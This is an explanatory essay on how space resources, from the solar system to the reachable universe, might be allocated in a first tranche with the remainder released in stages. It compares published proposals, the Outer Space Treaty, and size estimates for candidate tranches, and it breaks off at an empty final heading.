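# How much of space to divide first, and how to release the rest in stages

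## What there is to divide, and what dividing it in stages means

Space resources are the matter, energy and territory beyond Earth that people or their machines could use, including asteroids, planets, sunlight, other stars and eventually other galaxies. No state owns any of them now. If large-scale settlement becomes possible, somebody will have to decide who gets what, but they need not decide it all at once. They could immediately divide one portion, such as the solar system, the nearby stars or a fixed fraction of everything within reach, and release the rest later, on set dates or when set conditions are met.

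Until recently this was a question for the far future. Some writers now think it could arrive within decades, because of artificial intelligence.

### Why some writers expect settlement soon

The case for "soon" joins an argument about speed to an argument about physics, and different people made them.

The argument that growth could be very fast is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the paper puts the growth of AI research effort at 25-fold a year or more. Once AI systems together do as much research as all human scientists, total effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. Forethought estimates that, after allowing for diminishing returns, a 600-fold rise in effort over ten years would produce a century of technological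 progress in that decade. In its conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold. Industrial growth would then speed up too. Human labour now limits how fast factories can multiply, but if AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all of it, factories could build more factories, and output could double every few years or even months. Such growth would soon approach the limits of what Earth can supply, and space is the obvious place to continue it.

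In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within range. In their design, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work accelerates. Starting with one square kilometre of panels, the machines dismantle the whole planet in about 31 years. Launching the probes then takes at most six hours of the Sun's output. The six-hour figure depends heavily on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. With a 500-tonne replicator, their upper bound, the launches need between about 750 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

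Armstrong and Sandberg thought people might plausibly have self-replicating machines and AI "over the next few millennia", and did not expect any of this within decades. The forecast of rapid settlement therefore holds only if their engineering works and Forethought's acceleration happens, and either could fail. Forethought concedes that physical experiments and equipment would slow research, but doubts that they would slow it enough to prevent a century of progress in a decade. Forethought's second essay, *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), admits that the governments and companies involved do not seriously discuss rules for rapid expansion into space, presumably because they think such expansion is vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

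If it did happen, early allocations could last for several reasons. Forethought argues that within the solar system, a country or company that took the unclaimed resources first could outgrow everyone else without using force. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that further out, probes launched in one short burst might settle most of the places that anyone ever will, and they would carry whatever rules and values their senders chose. A rival who launched later at the same speed would never catch up. AI might also let a regime preserve itself better than any written constitution could, by copying its values unchanged into the systems that run it. 80,000 Hours still calls the link between governance now and governance in the long run "far from certain", which seems right.

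### How much there is

The table gives the scale in watts, the unit of power. The Sun's output and the star count for the Milky Way come from Armstrong and Sandberg. The other figures follow the philosopher Toby Ord: Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out how much of space a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. (He rounds the sunlight reaching Earth up to 2 × 10¹⁷ watts.)

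| | Power in watts | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 1.2 × 10¹³ | |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | one star |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | about 250 billion stars |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | about 20 billion galaxies, 10²¹ to 10²³ stars |

The Sun emits about two billion times as much power as Earth receives from it, and even that is a negligible part of what there is to divide.

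The reachable universe is everything that craft launched from Earth now could ever reach. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating, and galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for even light sent today to ever reach them. Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. Astronomers call this edge the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), which matches Ord's value.

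Published counts of the galaxies inside that edge disagree. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's prospects alongside far more capable AI, gives about 4 billion, a number taken from Armstrong and Sandberg. Ord calculates 17.5 billion and rounds up to 20 billion. Most of the gap has two causes. First, Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes leave at 99% of the speed of light and coast, losing speed as space expands, so they reach only about 13.3 billion light years. Ord's sphere has about 1.9 times the volume. Second, Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies. They assume 170 billion of these in the observable universe, the same figure as in *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper from 2003, whereas Ord uses a later estimate of a little over twice as many galaxies in the same space. Multiplied together, the two factors account for the fourfold difference.

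Ord's 20 billion is the better number to use, since it follows from the definition of what is reachable and does not depend on one probe design. In Ord's table, the starlight of these galaxies equals that of about a billion Milky Ways, and their star count equals that of anywhere from 4 billion to 400 billion, so the figures don't support reading the number as 20 billion Milky Ways. The number is also an upper limit, because reachable volume is proportional to the cube of speed. Craft that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much. The edge of the reachable region depends on the standard account of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on the number of galaxies within reach.

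Ord also finds that waiting loses very little of the space we could reach. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, which is one part in 5 billion. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the total, and it takes 50 million years to lose 1%. There is no physical reason to hurry, so any pressure to do so will come from rivals.

The second concerns enforcement. A craft can travel out and come back, or send a message back, only if it stays within half the radius of the reachable universe. Because volume grows quickly with distance, that inner sphere holds only about 2 billion galaxies. Nobody on Earth could ever learn whether settlers in the other reachable galaxies, nearly nine in ten of the total, had kept to their terms. Settlement there might well be permanent, and a title issued on Earth might be worth nothing.

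### A small example with two parties

Suppose two states, North and South, can reach only 100 star systems. In a one-shot division, they split all 100 today, 50 each. In a staged division, they allocate only some of them today, say 10. Those 10 are the first tranche, and the other 90 are the remainder. A tranche is a portion of space resources that the parties allocate at one time under one rule. The share rule determines how much of a tranche each party receives. Here the rule is equal halves, so each state receives five systems, but North and South could use an auction or a lottery instead, and they could choose a different share rule for each tranche.

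The two states also have to agree on how to release the remaining 90 systems. A release schedule is a list of dates: 30 systems in year 50, another 30 in year 100, and the last 30 in year 150. A trigger is a condition other than a date. For instance, the next 30 systems become available once inspectors confirm that neither state has sent craft into the remainder, however long that takes. The states can also combine the two, so that the second tranche is released only when the inspectors are satisfied, and no earlier than year 50.

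Five systems now and 45 later is a different bargain from 50 now, even though the totals match. If South breaks the agreement in year 20, and North is able to shut it out of the later rounds, South forfeits 45 systems. After a one-shot division it would have no future allocation to forfeit. This is leverage: the ability to secure a party's cooperation by what it stands to lose. How much leverage North has depends on South's patience, which economists express as a discount factor, the value today of one unit received one round later, between 0 and 1. South expects 15 systems in each of three later rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9 these are worth

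15 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 36.6 systems today,

and with a discount factor of 0.5 only about 13.1. An impatient South has much less to lose.

The example also shows what could cause a race, in which each side makes costly or risky efforts to get ahead of its rivals and take a larger share. If North and South bind themselves now to equal halves in every round, and both believe the commitment will hold, neither gains by racing. But if they leave the rules for dividing later rounds open, each has a reason to try to be the stronger party when the next negotiation starts.

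By year 100 the population might include newcomers who do not exist yet, such as digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have interests that count morally. North and South could still give them part of the last 60 systems. If the two states had divided everything at the start, the newcomers could only ask the owners for a share.

### Allocating, using and sending

Discussions of "claiming" space often conflate three separate acts: allocating a region, using it and sending craft to it. Allocating a region means deciding who holds the right to it, while using it means mining it, collecting its starlight or living there. North might hold title to five systems and leave them untouched for a thousand years. A company might mine a system under licence without owning it, and a survey ship might visit one that nobody has allocated. Forethought distinguishes these acts when it lists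 what a law could restrict. One of its suggestions is a clause permitting travel beyond the solar system only for verified scientific purposes.

The distinction matters because a promise to hold back the remainder may not stop anyone from occupying it. If North and South agree only that nobody owns the other 90 systems yet, either can still send craft there, and whoever owns those craft will hold the systems on release day, regardless of the share rule. Travel time makes this worse, because a craft moving at half the speed of light takes 40 years to reach a star 20 light years away. Any rule about launches must therefore take effect decades before the rule about title does.

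Conversely, the parties could allocate every distant galaxy tomorrow, send nothing for a million years, and lose Ord's 0.02%. The stars would burn fuel in the meantime, but Ord calculates that they radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Nobody knows whether later engineers can tap even a modest part of the remaining mass, but if they can (Ord mentions dropping matter into black holes, which releases 5.7% of its mass as energy), the starlight lost while waiting would matter little.

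### The law as it stands

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, provides that outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "is not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use or occupation, or any other means. The treaty also leaves all states free to explore and use space, and makes each state responsible for what its private companies do there.

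This is an awkward starting point for a staged division. Article II rules out allocation to states, so North and South would need an amendment or a new treaty before they could share out even the first 10 systems. Sending craft is largely unrestricted, although it is the most important act to control in a reserve.

Lawyers disagree about use, particularly about whether a company may own what it extracts. Those in favor say Article II bans only the appropriation of places, and they compare mining to fishing, where a crew owns its catch but not the sea. Opponents reply that Article II lists "use" among the forbidden means of appropriation, and that ore, unlike fish, is not replenished.

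Several governments have acted on the permissive reading. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States legislated for private property rights in space in 2015, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates later passed their own resource laws. More than 40 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles stating that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. China and Russia are organising a lunar programme under a separate framework. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have set stricter rules on resources, but the major space powers never backed it.

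As of 2026, no treaty binding those powers settles the point. A working group of the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is considering principles for resource extraction, under a work plan that runs to 2027. 80,000 Hours describes this process as slow moving. Forethought says it is still unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

The negotiators of 1967 were hardly thinking of whole planets. Under the permissive reading, an operator carrying out Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury would own all the rock and metal it removed. After 31 years that would be the entire planet, even though no one had ever claimed Mercury.

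## Existing proposals for a first division and a reserve

Space law has no rule for sharing out star systems. A few writers have suggested rules, mostly in a few sentences of documents on other subjects. They disagree about whether to divide a tenth of the reachable universe, a small patch of the Milky Way, or nothing for now.

### Dividing a first portion now

The fullest plan appears in the epilogue to *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) and in a supplement called the Space Governance Plan. *AI 2040* is a long scenario from the AI Futures Project that recommends what governments should do about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The front page lists the supplement under "Speculative Analysis". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote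 some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that discussing which auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

Readers' published replies to the epilogue and supplement give a rough outline of the arrangement. Delegates negotiate a treaty for space with the help of superintelligent advisers. Everyone receives a claim on part of the reachable universe. One reader estimates the expected size of each claim at a ten-billionth of the whole, or two of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. People who behaved altruistically share another 10% of resources as a reward. Universal rules forbid slavery and torture wherever people settle. Holders may sell their claims for assets on Earth, and as a result the wealthy end up controlling space. Because these permanent claims cover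 everything within reach, the epilogue's arrangement is a one-shot division.

According to a critic, the AI Futures Project also floats a staged alternative in the supplement, with 10% of resources handed out immediately, another 10% after 100 years, another 10% after 1,000 years, and more later. It is unclear from the critic's summary whether each 10% is a share of the original total or of what remains. The critic says the supplement also includes a possible waiting period before anyone can sell a claim, which the project itself calls somewhat paternalistic.

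The AI Futures Project is concerned about the years before any division. If people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will compete for position as superintelligence arrives, when they should be cooperating to make it safe. A share rule that everyone believes in would help prevent this. Releasing space in stages without such a rule would not, because each party would want to be stronger by the next round, as North and South did in the example above.

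The numbers probably deserve little weight. Answering questions from readers, a member of the project said that in practice people should mostly hand these problems to AI systems that are good at philosophy, and that the scenario gives details to show what a solution might look like. He agreed that AI may not become good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The reader who had raised that point also argued that if the delegates' advisers are capable enough to work out exactly what counts as torture, they could probably answer most other moral questions given slightly more time. The reader asked why the delegates would then sign a treaty before asking their advisers what an ideal civilisation looks like. This objection favours a small first tranche, or none.

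A critic of the epilogue would measure the first tranche by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years of Earth now and divide the rest into shells, each 1,000 light years thick. "Some future competition or civic process" would assign each shell. The critic would accept a first tranche that reflects existing wealth if politics requires it, provided most of space stays unallocated. The other proposed first tranche, a tenth of the reachable universe, contains about two billion galaxies, while the critic's lies well inside one.

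The critic objects that the epilogue shortens lives. Usable energy powers computation, and for people whose minds run on computers, more computation means more years of experience. Someone who owns a thousand galaxies could therefore live about a thousand times as long as someone who owns one. A permanent division would fix this difference in lifespan according to how wealth happened to be spread in the decade when AI overtook people. The critic admits that the owner of one galaxy would still live for an extraordinarily long time, but that person could never catch up.

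This argument counts against unequal shares, but it does not support dividing space in stages. Dividing everything equally today would answer it just as well if sales were banned, as the critic also suggests. The case for shells is instead that people can correct a bad rule between rounds, whereas they cannot correct a single permanent award. That seems right, as long as the people who did well out of the first round don't control the second. The critic recognizes this danger and says later rounds would need some adjustment for people who have used their early holdings to enhance themselves, but does not say what that adjustment would be.

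The shell proposal also has no rule for when to open each shell, though a competition or civic process would decide who gets the second one. A natural pace would be one shell every thousand years, the time a craft close to the speed of light takes to cross one. But the proposal doesn't require this, so the parties could open ten shells in a day or none for a million years.

Another reader pointed out that people could win later rounds by copying themselves or by quickly raising large numbers of loyal descendants. The critic would count all of a person's copies as one entity. Loyal descendants are harder to deal with because they are separate people. The critic answers that forcing them to share their maker's aims might violate their rights, but someone would have to detect this coercion, possibly across many star systems.

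### Dividing nothing yet

The philosopher William MacAskill would rather delay the decision on how to divide space. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests postponing large-scale mining and settlement, and restricting claims to resources beyond Earth in the meantime. States could ban people from owning or using certain types or quantities of resources, or require approval from several countries first. If states will not go that far, a non-binding agreement or a widely held norm might have some of the same effect. The limits could apply to the number of objects sent into orbit, to the rest of the solar system, or to everything outside it.

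Some of MacAskill's restrictions would start only when a condition is met. North and South would use a trigger to open a tranche, but MacAskill's "if... then" agreements would use one to close a tranche. A limit on claims might take effect only if an intelligence explosion (a very rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability) has begun, or once the space economy has grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments that consider these conditions far-fetched could sign without giving anything up today. The drawback is that when the space economy reaches 1%, those who own large amounts of equipment in space will have good reason to dispute the measurement.

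MacAskill proposes that any new space law or treaty include a clause that makes travel beyond the solar system, or claims to own anything there, conditional on international agreement. He thinks an advocate could get this included without much pushback, which is plausible, given how few officials take the subject seriously. But if governments give up nothing by accepting the clause, they may also find it easy to repeal once galaxies seem to be at stake. He leaves open which countries would have to agree, and to what. Requiring every country's agreement could let one holdout keep the remainder closed forever, while requiring only that of the leading powers could let them divide the remainder among themselves.

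MacAskill wants to wait because he thinks we don't yet have the wisdom to answer some questions, including how to use space resources and what rights AI systems should have. On such questions he wants laws that expire after perhaps 20 years unless someone renews them. The period could also be measured in "subjective" time, so that a law would expire after computers had performed a certain amount of computation. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living generation.

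MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, as a modern precedent. Its members began under interim agreements and after five years opened negotiations on definitive ones, which came into force four years later. He credits the temporary start with helping to get countries other than the United States to join. The comparison works for ownership but less well for settlement, because states can renegotiate who owns a distant galaxy but can't recall a probe already travelling there at close to the speed of light.

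The effect of an expiry date also depends on which law expires. If states adopt a 20-year ban on claims and can't agree to renew it, space opens to whoever is ready to launch. When a 20-year allocation expires, the holders lose their title and everyone has to negotiate again. MacAskill's clause on travel beyond the solar system handles deadlock better than an expiring ban would, because it keeps the remainder closed until states agree to open it.

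He thinks an agreement not to seize the solar system's unclaimed resources in the near term would have a side benefit. It would keep industry from using most of the Sun's output, which would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by about nine orders of magnitude. Governments would then have more time to react to the other changes that fast-improving AI might bring.

*Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a historical example to warn against dividing things early. Within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493, Spain and Portugal had negotiated a line splitting the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of what they were dividing, only accounts of a single trip to the Caribbean, and there was no consensus that Columbus had found a new continent. Brazilians speak Portuguese because of that line. The post concludes that it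 feels "much too soon" to divide up even the solar system.

It first recommends agreeing on a floor, a list of outcomes to rule out. Candidates include immortal sadistic dictators, forcing people to live forever against their will, a single stagnant culture everywhere, and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. People could start drafting this list now. Powerful groups may settle the future in a hurry, as Spain and Portugal did, and negotiators who are short of time tend to borrow existing language. The First Geneva Convention, for example, grew out of a book by a Swiss businessman who had come across the aftermath of a battle.

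A floor, such as the ban on slavery and torture in *AI 2040*, is compatible with any size of first tranche, but writing one is harder than it sounds. The AI Futures Project concedes that an advanced AI might have to reflect for some time before it could say precisely what such a ban covers. If that is true of torture, "stagnant monoculture" will be at least as hard to define.

### Near and distant resources for different values

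*Stratified Utopia* assigns resources near Earth to one kind of values and distant resources to another. An arrangement like this could make bargaining easier, because people differ in how much they care about location. Suppose one group wants recognisably human communities to flourish near Earth, and another wants as much happiness as possible to exist, wherever it is and whatever kind of mind feels it. The first group loses little by giving up galaxies a billion light years away, and the second loses little by giving up the solar system, which is a negligible part of the total. Each could get most of what it wants, whereas splitting every region evenly would serve both worse.

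This is a share rule, and it requires no reserve. The two groups could sign over the near and far regions on the same day. If they instead proceeded in stages from the inside outwards, the group that cares about home would get its entire share at the start, while the other group would have only a promise. They would need either a way to make that promise binding or a rule giving the second group part of the near region until its own tranche opens.

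### Keeping people out of the remainder

Any plan with a reserve needs a way to stop settlers from occupying the reserve early. In the supplement, the AI Futures Project mentions in passing that every probe sent to another star could carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to prevent the new colony from launching probes to seize resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops that remark into a proposal. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose nightwatchman state does nothing but enforce contracts, protect property and defend its people.

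Forethought argues that punishment comes too late in space. If an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy, the neighbours may not learn of it for millions of years, and each would rather leave the response to others. Even if defence is easier than attack, so that each star system could protect itself, one lawless system could still do great harm to the rest. It might burn up stars to send out ever faster probes and claim everything first. It might create suffering on an enormous scale behind defences that nobody can breach. If physics allows, it might even trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Forethought considers it statistically certain that, across billions of galaxies, some system would eventually go wrong.

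The nightwatchman would therefore act beforehand, holding overwhelming power within its colony and monitoring heavy industry and the creation of new AI systems so that nothing could grow strong enough to disable it. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed whatever rules people had set against racing, so the nightwatchman would spread as far as settlement did. It could also enforce contracts between distant parties who choose to be bound, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods.

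Forethought does not discuss tranches, and its proposal leaves open who should own what. But a machine that controls every departure could refuse launches into any region not yet allocated. Its instructions would have to cover unowned resources as well as those that, in the supplement's wording, "belong to others". This check would travel with the settlers, which would address the problem that people on Earth could never monitor them in most of the reachable galaxies.

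Forethought also says departures might have to wait until people have decided on the nightwatchman's design and rules after sufficient reflection. It may be better still to wait until technology is close to its limits, so that designers know which dangers to guard against. These conditions work as triggers for releasing everything beyond the solar system, although Forethought offers no test for sufficient reflection. Ord's figures suggest that physics would permit a long wait.

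After departure, the nightwatchmen would accept updates from legitimate authorities, for example when "everyone votes" for a new prohibition. But settlers in most reachable galaxies would be too far away to ever send a vote back to Earth, though Earth could keep sending them new rules for some time. A release rule for distant tranches would be fairer and simpler to run if it were fixed before launch and depended on something the nightwatchmen could check locally, such as a date.

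Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. Choosing the rules would itself be a lock-in event. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, and one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let determined people get around it. If all the machines were identical, a single bug could endanger every colony, but using different designs would make it more likely that one of them is faulty. People would also live under extensive surveillance, at least of their industry. Forethought suggests that the machines could switch themselves off once every reachable system is settled and the galaxies have drifted out of contact, since most lives might come after that point.

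The scheme depends on whether engineers can build a nightwatchman, an AI that provably enforces a short list of rules and does nothing more. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme if they can't. The nightwatchman would also need to be completely reliable, which Forethought accepts nobody can achieve today. This is a serious weakness for a staged division, because no other mechanism in these proposals could protect a distant reserve for long.

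### How far the proposals have got

| Proposal | Divided first | Share rule | Held back | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, epilogue | Everything reachable | A saleable claim for everyone, and 10% for people who behaved altruistically | Nothing | Does not apply |
| AI Futures Project, staged alternative | 10% of resources | Open | The other 90% | Dates: a century, a millennium, "and so on" |
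| Shells, from a critic of the epilogue | Everything within 1,000 light years | Existing wealth if politics demands it, then a competition or civic process | Everything further out | Open |
| MacAskill | Nothing for now | Open | Everything outside the solar system, and possibly much within it | International agreement |
| *Carving up the future* | Nothing for now | Open | Everything | Open, with agreement on a floor as the first step |
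| *Stratified Utopia* | No order required | Near resources to one kind of values, distant ones to another | Nothing necessarily | Does not apply |
| Nightwatchman, Forethought | Nothing outside the solar system until the rules are ready | Open | Everything outside the solar system | Sufficient reflection, and perhaps near-complete technology |

Only two of these proposals are worked out in much detail. The AI Futures Project gives a share rule, a list of universal rights and a suggestion for enforcing them, but it suggests staged release only as an idea alongside its main plan. Forethought works out how a guard would operate and what could go wrong with it, but leaves the question of ownership to others. MacAskill describes his list as brief and not deeply vetted, and expects many of its ideas to prove misguided or even harmful. The critic who proposed shells thought of them in a few minutes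 and says that better ideas surely exist. The two proposed sizes for a first tranche, 10% and 1,000 light years, are round numbers that look more like illustrations than calculated results.

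## The solar system, nearby stars or a fraction of everything: how large each first tranche is

The proposed first tranches vary enormously in size, from the solar system to the stars within 1,000 light years to a tenth of the reachable universe. To make the amounts easier to picture, the shares below assume an equal split among the 8.2 billion people alive now, though the parties could choose another rule.

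### What each candidate contains

The solar system is the Sun and everything that orbits it, out to the most distant comets. An equal share of the Sun's full output is

(3.8 × 10²⁶) ÷ (8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts per person.

That is roughly a quarter of the sunlight that strikes Earth, and almost 4,000 times the power humanity uses today.

The second candidate is every star within 1,000 light years of the Sun. Nobody has a complete list of these stars, so we have to estimate their number from the density of stars nearer the Sun. *The Initial Mass Function Based on the Full-sky 20-pc Census* (Kirkpatrick, Marocco and colleagues, 2023) reports about 3,600 stars and brown dwarfs (objects too light to burn hydrogen as stars do) within 20 parsecs, or 65 light years. About four in five are stars, which gives 0.086 stars per cubic parsec. A sphere 1,000 light years in radius has a volume of about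 1.2 × 10⁸ cubic parsecs, so at that density it would hold about 10 million stars.

However, the Milky Way is a disc, and its stars thin out above and below the middle. A typical estimate is that their density falls by a factor of 2.7 every 1,000 light years, which would reduce the total to about 7 million. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) assumes a higher local density, 0.14 stars per cubic parsec, which would give 17 million before any thinning. Ten million is probably right to within a factor of two. That is a ten-thousandth of the Galaxy's stars if there are 100 billion, the figure in *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012), and about a 25,000th if there are 250 billion, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume. About 820 people would have to share each of the ten million stars.

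The third candidate, 10% of the reachable universe, contains 2 billion galaxies by Ord's count, or 400 million by Armstrong and Sandberg's count of bright galaxies. An equal split of its starlight would give each person about an eightieth of the Milky Way's output.

| First tranche | Contents | Starlight in watts | Watts per person | Part of all reachable starlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | 1 star | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ |
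| Within 1,000 light years | about 10⁷ stars | 1.6 × 10³³ | 2 × 10²³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10% of the reachable universe | 0.4 to 2 billion galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁵ | 5 × 10³⁵ | 0.1 |

The middle row assumes that nearby stars are as bright on average as stars across the Galaxy, about 0.4 times the Sun's brightness.

Dividing the nearby stars first, instead of only the solar system, would make each person's share about four million times larger, yet the parties would still hold back more than 99.99999999% of everything in reach. Dividing a tenth of everything would make each share more than a trillion times larger again, which is 10¹⁹ times the share from the solar system alone. It is the only one of the three options that would noticeably reduce the amount held back.

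### Ways to measure a tranche

A distance limit is easy to state in a treaty but hard to apply, because distances to stars are uncertain and the stars move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe an object that earlier astronomers had placed about 20 parsecs away by assuming it was a single star. The Gaia space telescope showed that it was two stars of nearly equal brightness, so it had to be further away, outside their census. A boundary at 1,000 light years would cause many more such disputes, since two or three hundred thousand stars lie in the outermost ten light years of the sphere. A star moving at 30 kilometres per second relative to the Sun covers 100 light years in a million years, so the treaty would also have to say on what date the distance counts.

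Distance works less well in later rounds. Suppose the parties allocate shells 1,000 light years thick, as the critic of *AI 2040* suggested. The far edge of the Milky Way is little more than 100 shells away, but the Andromeda galaxy, the nearest large neighbour, is about 2.5 million light years away, with only stray stars and some small galaxies in between. The parties would have almost nothing to divide for more than 2,000 rounds, or over two million years at the pace of one shell every thousand years. Shells near the edge of the reachable universe would have the opposite problem, with about 3,600 galaxies in each. There would be 16.5 million rounds in all.

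Shells containing equal numbers of stars would avoid the empty rounds, but they would require a rule for what counts as a star. Including brown dwarfs would raise the total near the Sun by a quarter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues count each member of a double star separately, while a settler would probably see the pair as one place. Stars also differ greatly in value. A typical red dwarf, the most common kind of star, gives out at most a few per cent of the Sun's light, but Ord notes that the smallest may burn for trillions of years. A red dwarf's value therefore depends on how long its owner is prepared to wait for the energy.

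Mass is easy to abuse as a measure. The Sun makes up more than 99% of the mass of the solar system, so a rule that opened 1% of the system by mass could open every planet at once. Ord points out that 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or mostly very thin gas between the galaxies. A party entitled to 10% of the reachable universe by mass could therefore receive its full share without getting a single star.

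Defining the first tranche as a fraction of everything works better when we don't know how much there is. If astronomers find that they have missed half of all galaxies, a person entitled to a billionth still has a billionth. But a fraction doesn't specify which galaxies it contains, and near ones are worth more to most owners than far ones. The nearest tenth lies within 7.7 billion light years, just inside the distance from which a craft or message could still return to Earth. A ship travelling at the speed of light would take over 60 billion years to reach any galaxy in the most distant tenth. Ord expects small stars to still be burning by then, though many of today's other stars would have gone out.

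The parties could pick one galaxy in ten at random to avoid complaints about location. But each settled galaxy would then be surrounded by unallocated ones, which would be hard to protect. Dividing space into plots of equal volume is also unreliable unless the plots are very large. Ord says that matter only starts to look evenly spread on scales of about 300 million light years, so a smaller plot might fall in a rich cluster or an empty void.

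The size of "a tenth of everything reachable" also depends on how fast craft can travel. At a tenth of the speed of light, only about 20 million galaxies are within reach, so a tenth would be about 2 million. Below about 0.2% of the speed of light, craft leaving from Earth's position might not escape the Milky Way, in which case a tenth of everything reachable would be a tenth of one galaxy. A treaty that sets a percentage also needs to specify a speed or list the galaxies it covers.

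A natural boundary could avoid several of these problems. Ord observes that a civilisation would probably find it easier to make full use of one planet, solar system or galaxy than to move up to the next level. The edge of the Milky Way is a better boundary than one 1,000 light years away, which would cut through a crowded disc of stars, because anyone leaving the galaxy for Andromeda has to cross a huge gap. A first tranche of the whole Milky Way would give each person between 12 and 30 stars, depending on how many it contains, and still leave nearly everything for later.

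### The one-eighth rule

One fraction comes with an argument, but it covers only the solar system. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity use at most one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. This limit covers all generations combined. They exclude the Sun, and would also exclude Jupiter if its gravity makes mining impractical. People could visit and study the other seven-eighths but not use them as a resource.

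Elvis and Milligan worry about whether growth can be stopped in time. If the use of materials grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles about every 20 years, so it would go from one-eighth of what exists to all of it in about 60 years. They think people are bad at noticing this kind of growth until the last few doublings, when powerful interests already depend on its continuing. They take the 3.5% from iron, whose production rose about a thousandfold between 1800 and 1994, or ten doublings in 200 years. If industry in space grew at the same rate, it would use up the first eighth after about 400 years.

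A limit of a sixteenth or a thirty-second would give an earlier warning, but Elvis and Milligan reject such limits because a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error over five doublings, and because people might dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

Their limit would allow the use of one-eighth of the iron in the main asteroid belt, which is over a million times Earth's known reserves. That would make two million rings of steel girders around the Sun at Earth's distance, although Elvis and Milligan doubt that it would be enough to enclose the Sun. People who want the full 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts might therefore have to take a planet apart, as Armstrong and Sandberg planned to do with Mercury. The rule might permit this, because Elvis and Milligan prefer to measure planets by surface area, and Mercury has about 11% of the combined surface of Mercury, Venus and Mars, slightly less than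 an eighth. However, they say that the eighth is only an upper limit and that unusual places may deserve stronger protection.

For asteroids they would measure mass instead. Each sector of the solar system would have its own limit of one-eighth, and planners could allow heavier use of one in exchange for lighter use of another. They could also count material from the dwarf planet Ceres double, to encourage miners to go elsewhere. Elvis and Milligan expect companies to lobby over the choice of measure. Helium-3, for example, lies near the surface, so companies that mine it would prefer a limit on mass to a limit on area.

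The parties would also need to know what is there before they divided it. At the recent rate of 15 planetary missions a decade, visiting each of the solar system's nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years. Elvis and Milligan want a full inventory in about 40 years.

Their argument for one-eighth depends heavily on the growth rate, so the figure should not be applied without considering that rate. If use of materials doubled every year, which is within the range that Forethought thinks possible for output, people would exhaust the total three years after reaching one-eighth. To keep the 60 years of warning, they would have to stop at about a billionth of a billionth of the total. But institutions assisted by AI might also react faster and not need 60 years.

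Expanding into new territory would delay running out of material only briefly. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the Kuiper Belt, the icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the main asteroid belt. At 3.5% growth, that would last about 60 more years, and the more distant Oort cloud of comets would add another 80 years.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits how long growth can stay exponential. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* considers settlement that grows by 2% a year, and finds that the frontier would have to move at the speed of light by some point between the years 2900 and 3400. If a sphere of radius r expands at speed v, its volume grows by a proportion 3v/r each year. At the speed of light, this is 2% when r is 150 light years and 0.3% when r is 1,000 light years. The one-eighth rule guards against the last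 three doublings of exponential growth. Because growth can't stay exponential outside the solar system, the rule gives no reason to set the first tranche at an eighth, or a tenth, of the galaxies.

The rule also limits use without determining who may take the first eighth. It doesn't provide for a later release of the other seven-eighths, although Elvis and Milligan would drop the limit if growth stopped being exponential or people found a reliable way to stop it.

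### Choosing a size while people are still learning

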